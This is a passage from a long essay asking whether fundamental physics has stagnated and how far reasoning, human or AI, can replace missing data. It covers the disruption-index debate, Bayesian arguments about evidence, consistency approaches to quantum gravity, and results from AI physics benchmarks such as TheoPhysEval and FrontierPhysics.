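The most disputed evidence comes from Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using a score called the CD index. If later researchers cite a paper without citing the older work it refers to, the paper has probably made that work less relevant, and the index counts it as disruptive. The score is

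CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, B is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 80, B is 20 and R is 100, the score is 0.3. The highest possible score is 1 and the lowest is −1. Counting citations over five years, James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

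In the physical sciences, the average disruption score fell from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, but the total number of papers grew enormously. Park and colleagues also found that the wording of titles had become less varied.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found a fault in the data. If the database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. The original data included 972,161 papers with this score, but a software error had left them out of the published charts. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers with a score of 1 and no listed references, and 93 did have references that were missing from the database. Such errors are more common among older papers. Without the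 papers that score 1, the decline almost disappears for papers and shrinks for patents.

*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026, nearly three years after its authors submitted it. By then its title said only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, but VUB, the Brussels university where most of the authors work, announced that correcting for the artefacts removes almost all of it.

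The original team's reply appeared the same day, according to INSEAD, Park's business school. An earlier version, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), faults the critics' main database because about a fifth of the entries the team could check were not research. These included obituaries, book reviews and 24 picture books about the monkey Curious George. The team then applied the critics' own statistical correction to the original data and still found a fall of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which they note is about the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

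Both sides appear to be partly right. The corrected fall of 0.082 is statistically solid, but it is less than a quarter of the raw fall in the physical sciences. This comparison is rough because the corrected figure covers all fields and allows for other changes in publishing. Longer reference lists may explain some of the remaining fall. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that the index is bound to fall as papers cite more work. According to The Economist, a reanalysis by the same group found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

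*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness, including some that don't use citations. Three of its five authors are the original team, and many of the studies use the same kind of index. One covers 647,000 papers from the American Physical Society's journals and finds a steady decline since the 1940s. But Holst and colleagues studied a smaller set of papers from that society and found that the decline almost disappeared when they removed papers with a score of 1.

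Even a perfectly measured decline would be weak evidence of stagnation in the foundations of physics. The score fell fastest in the decades after 1945, when physicists were building the Standard Model, and more slowly after about 1980, when the critics say progress had stopped. It can also be misleading for individual discoveries. David Baltimore's 1970 paper showed that some viruses copy their genes from RNA into DNA, which most biologists had thought impossible, yet it scores −0.55. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index as a measure of innovation altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*.

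### What physicists have discovered since the 1970s

The clearest counterexample to the critics' claim is the 1998 experimental finding that neutrinos have mass. In the original Standard Model of the 1970s, neutrinos have no mass, and giving them mass requires at least seven new constants, whose values theorists cannot predict.

Cosmic acceleration, discovered the same year, is harder to classify. In a comment on Hossenfelder's article, Nicholas Suntzeff, who co-founded one of the two teams that found it, disputed her statement that experiments since the 1970s had only confirmed existing theories. Hossenfelder replied that an observation is not an inconsistency if an existing theory can explain it. General relativity can explain the acceleration with a constant that Einstein introduced in 1917, but nobody had known that the constant was needed, and it represents about 70% of the energy in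 the universe. In Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries*, Horgan, who expects no more revolutions, called the acceleration "by far the most thrilling" discovery of recent decades.

The Higgs boson and gravitational waves fit the critics' description better, because theorists had predicted them 48 and 99 years before physicists detected them. Gravitational waves gave astronomers a new way to observe black holes, but everything they have seen this way so far agrees with general relativity.

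The hints from DESI that dark energy is weakening could be more important. Current theory treats dark energy as constant, so physicists will have to add something new to it if the hints are right. Other promising anomalies have faded. Quanta Magazine reported in April 2026 that experiments had all but ruled out sterile neutrinos, hypothetical particles that had seemed to explain decades of odd results. In July, new calculations apparently resolved a 25-year-old puzzle in particle physics, although the magazine noted that they clashed with other measurements.

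Physics outside the foundations is not stagnating. Yunger Halpern (2018), in *Theoretical physics has not gone to the dogs*, points out that most theorists do not work on quantum gravity, and that theorists and experimenters have made rapid progress together in other areas. For example, physicists at Harvard can use tweezers made of light to arrange more than 50 atoms as they like. This is a good answer to the claim that physics as a whole is in trouble, but Hossenfelder's claim doesn't cover such work.

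The critics are therefore right that general relativity and the Standard Model are still the basic theories, and that nobody has united them. They go too far when they say that experiments have found nothing new. Experiments have produced two major surprises in about fifty years, although that is a slow rate compared with the first half of the twentieth century.

### Whether the field is dying or hard

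In *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, Wolchover (2026) asked particle physicists how they saw their field more than 13 years after the Higgs boson was discovered. Adam Falkowski, who had predicted in 2012 that jobs would gradually disappear, thought the experimental side was dying. He saw no sign of anything new within reach of the next collider and had watched talented young physicists leave.

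Cari Cesarotti, a theorist at CERN, thought that the field was hard but not dead, and that predictions of its death were contributing to its decline by discouraging students from looking for new discoveries. Matt Strassler of Harvard said that the LHC's data could still contain traces of low-mass particles that nobody has searched for properly. He thought that physicists had enjoyed 125 lucky years in which one discovery led to the next, and that their luck had run out for now.

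A field can be shrinking and also face a hard problem, and each condition can make the other worse. Whether there is a limit on what physicists can discover depends on why the problem became hard.

### Four explanations

The rival explanations can be compared by what each predicts would happen if physics received more of something.

| Explanation | More money for experiments | More ideas of the usual kind | Better methods for choosing ideas |
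|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments cost too much | more discoveries | little effect | more discoveries for the same money |
| Nature has no new particles within reach | more null results | no effect | fewer wasted searches, but no new particles |
| Theorists use poor methods | little effect | more wrong predictions | progress, even with existing data |
| There is no stagnation | discoveries continue | progress continues | little effect |

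**Cost.** Hossenfelder describes a vicious circle. As experiments become more expensive, physicists can afford fewer of them and make fewer accidental discoveries. Without discoveries, they don't develop the technology that would make experiments cheaper. The theorist Alessandro Strumia writes in a comment on Woit's article that colliders still use electromagnetism and ordinary matter because the heavier particles they have produced are almost useless for building better colliders.

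The LHC tested what more money can do. It far exceeded the Tevatron's energy and found the Higgs boson, but no particle outside the Standard Model. This is evidence that a large increase in spending won't necessarily bring a breakthrough, but it doesn't show what a 100 TeV collider would find.

Cheaper experiments provide some support for the cost explanation. Projects that cost far less than the LHC discovered neutrino mass and cosmic acceleration by measuring things that nobody had measured well before. But these are only two successes, and many other inexpensive experiments, such as those looking for a separation of charge in the electron, have found nothing.

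Before the LHC started, many theorists expected it to find new particles that would explain why the Higgs boson is so light. The Higgs boson's mass is 125 GeV, about 10^-17 of the Planck energy. Quantum fluctuations should push the mass up towards the highest energies in the theory, unless large contributions cancel almost exactly. According to Wolchover, Edward Witten proposed in 1981 that extra particles only slightly heavier than the Higgs boson could solve the problem. Supersymmetry was the most popular version of this idea.

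No such particles have appeared. A physicist who accepted this reasoning in 2008 might have given the LHC a 90% chance of finding them by now. On that estimate, the null result is ten times as likely if there are no such particles in the LHC's range as if the reasoning was right. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest versions of the idea, but theorists can always propose that the particles have higher masses.

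The explanation that new particles are beyond the LHC's reach is almost impossible to confirm. Wolchover notes that they could be up to a million billion times too heavy for it to make. Each null result rules out a little more of that range, and a single discovery would refute the explanation. Until there is a discovery, the data look the same whether the next particle is just out of reach or does not exist.

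In Nautilus, Hossenfelder blames the stagnation of fundamental physics on the way theorists choose their ideas, and denies that physicists lack data. By her count, theorists made tens of thousands of predictions of new particles and effects for the LHC, and none has come true. Many of the underlying theories resolved no contradiction in existing physics and only made it look more elegant or natural. She recommends working on mathematically well-defined problems, such as the conflict between quantum mechanics and general relativity, and ending rewards for working on whatever is popular. Hunter (2025), in *Sabine Hossenfelder on AI, bad physics, and why science needs reform*, reports that she still blamed groupthink six years later and expected AI-written papers to make things worse at first.

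Decades of new theories in the usual style have produced no confirmed discovery. That is what we would expect if theorists' methods were to blame, but it would also be likely if no discovery were within reach, so it doesn't show that the methods are at fault. The number of wrong predictions is not strong evidence either, because most of them were alternatives to one another and at most a few could have been right whatever methods theorists used.

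In another comment on Woit's article, Peter Shor points out that bold speculation worked very well between 1900 and 1975. Max Planck's proposal that energy comes in packets and Paul Dirac's picture of empty space as a sea of electrons both seemed baseless at the time. Experiments soon separated the good guesses from the bad. If Shor is right, the supply of experiments has changed more than theorists' habits have.

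Hossenfelder's advice to choose a well-defined problem has had a partial test, because physicists have worked for decades on the conflict between quantum mechanics and general relativity. So far, choosing such a problem has not been enough. When a reader of her article asked how her advice differed from the reasoning that led to string theory, she replied that the original motivation was fine, but that string theorists never showed that their theory solves the problem and kept adding fixes when it ran into trouble. That may be fair to string theory, but loop quantum gravity started from the same conflict and has no experimental support either.

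The discovery of cosmic acceleration is evidence against another part of her argument, that physicists can no longer expect results if they "just look". Suntzeff explained that his team wanted to know how fast the expansion of the universe was slowing down because nobody had a useful measurement, not because there was an inconsistency to resolve. They found that it was speeding up. Super-Kamiokande's designers hoped to see protons decay, but the detector instead showed that neutrinos have mass.

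Nobody has properly tested what better methods would achieve. A funding agency could pay some theorists to work on contradictions and fund others in the usual way, but it might have to wait decades to compare the two groups, and without new experiments it would struggle to judge who had succeeded.

Michelangelo Mangano of CERN told Wolchover that a lack of positive results doesn't mean physicists are stuck or wasting their time. The LHC's more precise measurements add to knowledge, since some consequences of the Standard Model are very hard to calculate. On this view, the years from 1900 to 1975 were exceptional, and today's pace is normal.

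If this explanation is right, discoveries should continue at roughly the present rate. No discovery since 1998 has changed the basic theories, but if such discoveries come about once every 25 years on average, a gap of 28 years or more would occur by chance about a third of the time. A confirmed change in dark energy would be the best evidence for this view. If the DESI signal disappears and the next generation of experiments also finds nothing, it will be harder to defend.

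### What stagnation would say about a ceiling

In the discussion of Woit's article, Strumia said that the problem was caused by physics, not sociology, because higher energies require ever larger machines. Hossenfelder disagreed, answering that greater precision can replace higher energy and that experimenters could also study quantum effects in systems of many particles, where she thinks a breakthrough is more likely. Woit agreed with Strumia about the original cause but thought that theorists had then made things worse by refusing to abandon failed programmes.

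Hossenfelder blames both cost and method for the stagnation in fundamental physics, and she expects better choices to bring progress without a larger collider. People who cite her as evidence that physics has hit a physical limit leave out her criticism of method. If that criticism is right, a scientist with better judgement, human or artificial, could make progress with existing data.

Cost is a weaker obstacle than a ceiling on discovery, because a richer society could pay for at least some of the missing experiments. If physicists could establish that a given energy range contains no new particles, their absence would not be a limit on knowledge, since nothing in that range would be left to discover. The stagnation would support the argument for a ceiling only if decisive evidence exists but lies beyond any possible experiment, and fifty years of null results cannot show that.

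## How far reasoning can replace missing data

If Hossenfelder is right about theorists' methods, physicists could learn more from the data they already have. This contradicts the third premise of the argument for a ceiling, that no reasoning from existing data can replace the missing data. Probability theory shows fairly precisely when that premise holds.

### What evidence can separate

Suppose physicists are comparing two theories, A and B. Their prior odds express how much more they believe in A than in B before an observation, and their posterior odds do the same afterwards. The two are related by

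posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that either hypothesis A or hypothesis B must be right, and a scientist starts with odds of 1 to 4 on A, or a 20% chance. An experiment then gives a result that had a 90% chance of occurring under A and a 30% chance under B. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and the chance of A rises to 43%. Two more results like it would raise the chance to 87%.

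If the result had been 90% likely under both theories, the ratio of the two probabilities would be 1 and the odds would stay at 1 to 4. A cleverer reasoner would get the same answer, because the ratio depends only on what the theories predict. If the theories make the same predictions about everything observable, no result will change the odds.

But a ratio only slightly above 1 can still provide strong evidence over many observations, because ratios from independent observations multiply. An average ratio of 1.01 favours the true theory by about 100 to 1 after 463 observations.

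| Average ratio per observation | After 100 observations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.001 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | 21,000 | 10^43 |

A crude analysis might get a likelihood ratio of 1.001 from each observation, and a better one 1.01. When the ratios from a thousand observations are multiplied together, the crude analysis leaves the question open and the better one practically settles it. Intelligence can therefore gain a lot from existing data, but no analysis can extract more information than the data contain. Multiplying the ratios also fails if the observations share an error. A badly calibrated detector will mislead a physicist as badly after a million events as after a thousand.

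The number of observations needed rises quickly as the predictions get closer. For measurements with bell-curve errors, a ratio of 1.01 means the two predictions differ by about a seventh of the error in one measurement. If the difference is ten times smaller, telling the predictions apart takes a hundred times as many measurements.

Testing theories of quantum gravity can require more data than the observable universe contains. Quantum gravity is expected to change the fluctuations from inflation by about one part in 10^11. Distinguishing two theories that differ by that much, at odds of 100 to 1, would take about 2 × 10^23 independent fluctuations. Ma and Scott estimated that the whole observable universe has at most 10^15.

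Some theories cannot be told apart even with unlimited data. In 1904 Hendrik Lorentz explained why nobody could detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light. He proposed that moving objects shrink and moving clocks slow down by just enough to hide the motion. A year later Einstein derived the same effects from special relativity, which has no ether. The two theories predict the same result for every experiment on steadily moving objects, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Physicists chose Einstein's theory for good reasons that concern the prior odds, namely that an undetectable ether explains nothing and that his theory led to general relativity.

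The formula also compares only theories that someone has thought of. A more intelligent scientist can think of a new theory, or work out a prediction that nobody had managed to calculate, and either may turn old data into strong evidence.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, makes the boldest claim about what intelligence can do with little data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the stars begin to flicker in binary code at one bit per second. Humanity, whose average IQ in the story is 140, receives a grid of 4,194,304 bits and studies it for ten years before the next one arrives. The grids are frames of a film, and by the third frame physicists have a good partial theory of the world shown in the film.

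Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He says that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame and be seriously considering it, though it might still find Newton's theory more likely.

He accepts that one bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. But a single frame from a cheap webcam contains about seven million bits before compression, and the equations of general relativity can be written in far fewer. His ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives shorter ones a higher prior probability, though no real computer could carry it out.

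In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied by asking what a reasoner could learn from the frames. One frame rules out a vast number of possible worlds. Two frames might show that the apple is a solid object turning in three dimensions, because its markings shift more near the middle than at the edges. With three, the reasoner could begin to think about acceleration. Each later frame adds less, and the 21st contains almost nothing new.

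Nothing in the frames shows that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 3 × 10^-12 newtons. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a nanometre. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller, apparently because the calculation treats the apples as weighing a kilogram.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder. The frames show two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which on its face is evidence against Newton's law. To keep the law, the reasoner would have to assume an unseen object some 10^25 times heavier than anything in view.

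Simpler explanations fit just as well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics from software that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

The likelihood ratio shows where each of them is right. General relativity changes an apple's acceleration by roughly one part in a billion, and an observer who has to estimate the strength of gravity from the same film would get a slightly different value. The likelihood ratio between Einstein's theory and Newton's is therefore practically 1. If Einstein's theory takes 100 more bits to write down, Solomonoff induction gives it prior odds of about 1 to 10^30 relative to Newton's, and those odds would barely change whether the observer saw three frames or three million.

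This does not refute Yudkowsky's literal claim, which is only that the reasoner would consider general relativity. Bernhard Riemann worked out the necessary geometry in the 1850s without using observations of falling apples. But on that literal reading, the apple contributes almost nothing, and a reasoner with so many hypotheses and no way to choose between them could not use general relativity to predict anything. titotal reads the passage as saying that the reasoner would find the theory fairly probable, and refutes that stronger claim.

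titotal goes too far in concluding that a machine can't deduce the laws of physics "without the actual experiments". Other people's experiments will do, and so will astronomy, where nobody controls anything. Nor will a real artificial scientist start from a film of an apple. It will have the recorded results of several centuries of measurement, and the useful question is how much those results can still reveal.

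### What Einstein had to go on

In a small closed room on a steadily accelerating spaceship, no experiment can distinguish the acceleration from gravity, because everything falls at the same rate in both cases. In 1907 Einstein stopped treating this as a coincidence. He reasoned that if nothing can distinguish gravity from acceleration, they must be the same thing locally, and a theory of one must be a theory of the other.

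The observation behind this idea, that bodies fall equally, was old. According to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), Newton had checked this with pendulums to one part in 1,000, and Loránd Eötvös later improved the precision to one part in a billion. Newton's theory allowed for equal fall but did not explain it.

The second fact was that the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns by about 574 arcseconds a century, of which the pull of the other planets explains all but 43. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier put the unexplained part at 38, the figure that titotal uses, and Simon Newcomb corrected it to 43 in 1882. Astronomers first suspected a hidden planet, which they called Vulcan, but nobody could find it.

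Einstein also relied heavily on the requirement that physical theories be consistent with each other. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while in special relativity no influence travels faster than light. Einstein therefore knew, without any new measurement, that one of the two theories had to change.

But consistency did not lead him straight to the answer. In 1911 he calculated from the equivalence of gravity and acceleration how much the Sun should bend starlight, and got half the correct value, because he did not yet know that space is curved as well as time. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann published a theory that gave Mercury an extra 18 arcseconds. Einstein kept working on it for two more years. In November 1915 he arrived at the final equations, which give an extra turn per orbit of

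6πGM/(a(1 − e²)c²)

where M is the Sun's mass, a is the orbit's average radius and e is a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or 43 a century. The formula has no adjustable number in it.

General relativity also had a consistent rival. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had published a theory of gravity that obeyed special relativity and made all bodies fall equally. It predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century. Einstein quoted the observed value as 45 forwards, give or take 5. If the errors follow a bell curve, this measurement favours general relativity over Nordström's theory by more than 10^23 to 1. A bell curve isn't reliable that far from its centre, but the measurement still clearly favours general relativity.

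The same number was much weaker evidence against Newton's theory combined with unseen matter near the Sun. If such matter could have produced any value between 0 and 100 arcseconds, the ratio is only about 7, which is why the 1919 eclipse mattered so much.

Einstein's success is therefore a poor example of pure thought replacing data. He had one extremely accurate fact that nobody else had recognized as a clue, one anomaly to check his answer against, and a contradiction between two well-tested theories. Later work makes the role of reasoning look larger. In 1971 David Lovelock proved that in four dimensions, only Einstein's equations are possible if gravity is the curvature of spacetime, energy is conserved locally and the equations involve nothing beyond second derivatives. His proof still leaves two constants free, the strength of gravity and a constant that could explain cosmic acceleration.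 Astronomers had to measure the value of the second.

### A machine that stops at 1911

In *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026), the transcript of a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis suggests training an AI system on nothing later than 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. He regarded this as a test of full human-level intelligence, and said in February that AI systems could not yet pass it and were still a few years away.

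*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general procedure. A committee of experts would choose a past breakthrough without telling the developers which one, then give the system everything people knew before the breakthrough and nothing they learned afterwards.

The second requirement is hard to meet because a modern language model has read about relativity thousands of times. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how much this matters by giving a model with 20 billion parameters five pairs of rival explanations, including relativity and Lorentz's ether, and asking which explanation in each pair was the reinterpretation. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when it saw arbitrary labels instead. The exception was relativity, where it scored 100% with arbitrary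 labels because it could recognise the formula whatever the symbols were called.

Several groups have instead trained models only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model with a training cutoff of 1930. Later knowledge still leaks in through wrongly dated documents and modern notes in old books. Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese report on these projects, says that the 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures the leak by checking whether a model knows about events after its cutoff, using a set of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025.

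The first results are poor. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it some of the main clues, including the photoelectric effect and Einstein's thought experiment about a falling lift. Science and Technology Daily reports that the model once described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, close to the idea of the photon, but mostly imitated the language of old physics books. These models are small and were trained on little text compared with the leading systems of 2026, so their failures are almost no evidence of what a larger one could do.

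Zahavy sees a more fundamental obstacle. He argues that language models can do induction, which finds patterns in many cases, and deduction, which derives consequences from assumptions, but are "structurally incapable" of abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. Einstein needed abduction because he had too few data for induction and no axioms to deduce from. Zahavy argues that language models would need a simulated physical world to experiment in, as Einstein did in his imagination.

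An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gives this some support. They showed a model the orbits in many simulated solar systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law. It learned something about the orbits, but produced a different and wrong law of gravity for each system. The data were sufficient to find the right law, so the fault lay in the method. Yet in May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan described the disproof as a real conceptual advance, which is hard to reconcile with a structural barrier.

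If Zahavy's argument is correct, it is discouraging for language models but encouraging for physics, because it means that scarce data did not stop Einstein and need not stop a scientist with the right abilities.

Passing the 1911 test would not show that a machine can make up for missing data, because people choose the test knowing that the evidence available in 1911 was enough. Nobody knows whether today's evidence is enough for quantum gravity. A fairer comparison would include questions that the evidence of the time could not answer. For example, no reasoner in 1911 could have worked out the present density of dark energy.

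### Consistency and quantum gravity

Like Einstein in 1907, physicists face a contradiction between two well-tested theories, and some hope that consistency will narrow the choice of theories even further this time. They study scattering amplitudes, the quantities whose squares give the probabilities of what comes out of a collision. For an amplitude to make sense, the probabilities must add up to 1, effects must not come before their causes, and observers moving at different speeds must agree on the result. The same formula must also describe related processes in which an incoming particle is exchanged for an outgoing antiparticle.

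These conditions connect low energies to energies that nobody can reach. In a simple case without gravity, the amplitude for two particles that barely deflect each other grows at low energy as cs², where s is the square of the collision energy. The conditions then require that

c = (2/π) ∫ σ(s)/s² ds

where σ(s) is the total cross-section and the integral runs over all higher energies. A cross-section can't be negative, so c must be positive. If an experiment found a negative c, no theory that meets the conditions could explain it, whatever happens at the Planck energy. Gravity weakens this argument because its unlimited range makes the total cross-section infinite, but theorists have found related bounds that survive. As *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* (2026) explains, they have turned such conditions into increasingly tight limits on the constants of effective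 theories.

*Strings from Almost Nothing* (2025) goes much further and argues that string theory follows from a few assumptions about scattering. Consistency forces the amplitude for two particles scattering into two to vanish at certain values. The paper then assumes that it vanishes nowhere else and that collisions become extremely soft at high energy. The only solutions are the string formulas, including the one Gabriele Veneziano wrote down in 1968. *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap* (2026) reaches Veneziano's formula differently, by minimizing one low-energy constant. The minimum is π²/6 in suitable units, and under some further assumptions only Veneziano's formula attains it.

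These results are impressive, but they depend heavily on extra assumptions. The correct theory need not have the fewest zeros or the smallest constant. The calculations in *Strings from Almost Nothing* also cover only the first approximation to the simplest kind of collision, and *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* assumes the maximum possible amount of supersymmetry, which our world does not have at the energies tested so far. A theorist who prefers loop quantum gravity could accept every calculation but reject an assumption.

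*Completeness from Gravitational Scattering* (2025) uses the same methods to test a more general conjecture, that in any theory of quantum gravity every allowed value of electric charge must belong to some actual state. Such results would help physicists whichever theory is right, because they rule out effective theories that look acceptable only when gravity is ignored.

Even a proof that string theory is the only consistent option would not show which string universe is ours. The theory needs six or seven curled-up extra dimensions. Their shape can have hundreds of holes, and a field threading each hole can take perhaps ten values. With 500 holes, that makes 10^500 combinations, the often quoted number. Each combination can have its own particles and forces. A later count for a single family of shapes gave 10^272,000.

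Existing data could eliminate nearly all of these solutions. The Standard Model and the masses of neutrinos involve about 25 constants. If physicists knew each constant to four digits, and if the solutions were spread evenly, only one solution in 10^100 would match. That would still leave 10^400 solutions that fit the data about equally well. The theory might instead produce patterns that leave far fewer, or none. Finding out is a hard problem of calculation. Frederik Denef and Michael Douglas showed in 2006 that even in a simplified model, finding a solution with a small enough density of dark energy is NP-complete. More reasoning would help even without more data, although possibly not enough.

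*Strings from Almost Nothing* points out that string theory makes one sharp prediction. Gravitational collisions at or below the Planck energy should produce a particular series of heavy, rapidly spinning particles. So for some possible observations, the likelihood ratio between string theory and its rivals is not 1. Physicists could tell the theories apart if they could reach that energy, but nobody can build the accelerators needed.

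### Belief before the test

Richard Dawid, a philosopher who trained as a physicist, argued in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that physicists can have good reason to believe a theory before anyone tests it. He gives three grounds. The first is that people have searched hard for alternatives and found none. The second is that earlier theories in the same research tradition, above all the Standard Model, were confirmed when they were eventually tested. The third is that the theory explains things its inventors weren't trying to explain. String theory, for example, began as an account of the strong force and turned out to include gravity.

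The odds formula applies to the first ground, with the physicists' failed search for alternatives as the observation. If no alternative exists, the search is certain to fail. If it would also fail 60% of the time when alternatives did exist, its failure favours their absence by a ratio of only 1.7. If a far more thorough search, by people or machines, would miss existing alternatives only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 10. So Dawid is right that such facts can count as evidence, but their weight depends on how good physicists are at finding alternatives, which nobody has measured. Supporters of loop quantum gravity also deny that the search has failed.

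The cosmologist George Ellis and the astronomer Joseph Silk objected in a 2014 *Nature* article, *Defend the Integrity of Physics*. They feared that physicists would begin to exempt their most ambitious theories from testing, which would give the public less reason to trust science. They argued that conclusions that follow from mathematics need not apply to the real world, and that experiments have refuted many elegant theories, including Georgi and Glashow's unified theory. They proposed asking the supporters of any theory what evidence would persuade them to give it up, and considering the theory unscientific if the answer is none.

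Dawid agrees that a theory needs empirical tests before physicists can treat it as established. The disagreement is about how confident they can justifiably be before then. Theories with this kind of support have a mixed record. Physicists found the Higgs boson, but not the rapid proton decay that Georgi and Glashow predicted or the supersymmetric particles that many theorists expected at the LHC. Dawid's grounds are therefore a reasonable guide to which theory physicists should work on, but far weaker evidence than Mercury's 43 arcseconds were for Einstein's theory.

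## What AI systems have done in physics so far

AI's use in theoretical physics gives some direct evidence of what extra reasoning achieves without new data. Edward Witten has credited Anthropic's Claude Opus in his papers. Juan Maldacena, another leading string theorist, told Kagan-Kans that he used OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches. In October a Turkish physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation.

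### Fifty unpublished problems

A language model may reproduce the answer to a published problem from its training data instead of solving it. Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru therefore asked other experts for problems that they had solved but never published. He and his colleagues collected 50 of them in TheoPhysEval, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. An expert would typically need a day or less to solve each one, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer.

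Most problems in TheoPhysEval involve adapting a known calculation to a new case, and none requires a new theory, as the 1911 test does. In one problem, the solver must find the time at which the entropy of a certain black hole's radiation stops rising. A published paper had solved a similar problem for a five-dimensional spacetime, but this one has four dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, change its equations and write a program to solve them. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker AI systems used the five-dimensional formulas without changing them.

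Chandra and colleagues ran each system once with access to the web and once without.

| System | Solved with web access (of 50) | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Running Astra with web access cost $116 for the whole set, or about $2.30 a problem. Most systems did about as well without web access, although many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few problems could be due to chance.

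Astra at first scored close to 90%. When Raju's team gave it the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it instead pointed to subtle errors in the solutions, and the experts agreed. One of the faulty answers was by Andreas Karch, who now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it finds something to correct in almost all of them.

Astra failed only one of the 50 problems, which was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No other system solved it either. Chandra and colleagues kept it because researchers sometimes have to work out the underlying physics from slightly imprecise data. This task is closer to discovering a law than the others are, but its wording also contains a trick, so failing it is only weak evidence about whether Astra could discover one.

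The benchmark could not have produced a breakthrough, because the organisers advised contributors to publish any important result themselves. Chandra and colleagues suggest several reasons why none has come from elsewhere. Before reaching a well-defined calculation, a physicist has to build a theory, choose a good question about it and put that question into a form that someone can calculate. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still interesting. In the group's experience, current agents are bad at changing direction like this, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot quantify these impressions.

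AI systems have contributed to some new results. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro helped researchers study a class of interactions between gravitons. Physicists had long assumed that these interactions never happen, but the researchers showed that they can under certain conditions. Giorgio Parisi, who won a Nobel Prize in 2021, and Francesco Zamponi used AI agents while proving an identity about how tightly packed particles jam. Both results are new consequences of existing theories, so they needed no new measurements.

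### Whole research projects

AI systems do much worse when they have to plan the work themselves. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 56 tasks that 42 physicists made from their own past research. The original projects took about 270 days on average. An agent receives brief instructions, like those a professor might give at the start of a project, and has ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper.

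The agent passes a task only if its numbers match the known results and its work meets the requirements that the task's author considers essential to good science. A second AI system judges whether the work meets those requirements. You and colleagues tested 22 models, some of them at two settings, and gave each three attempts at every task, or 168 attempts per model at each setting. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 46 passes (27%). GPT-6 Astra passed 39 at its highest setting. Opus got all the numbers right in 77 attempts, but 31 of those failed because its research or its paper didn't meet another essential requirement.

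Physicists then read the records of all 168 attempts by Astra at its second-highest setting. The graders had failed 143 of them, nine only because of faults in the grading. Of the 143, 48% involved reasoning that was not rigorous enough, 34% poor physical intuition and 27% poor use of the literature. Apart from the nine, the failures were not mainly due to wrong calculations or gaps in knowledge. A typical mistake was to check a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result. In other cases, the agent failed to see which source of error mattered most in an experiment.

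The contrast with TheoPhysEval suggests that choosing what to calculate, and doubting the answer, are now harder for AI systems than the calculation itself. The low scores do not show that the systems are worse than physicists, who took months over the same projects. Missing data does not explain the scores either, because every task came from completed research, for which the evidence was known to be sufficient.
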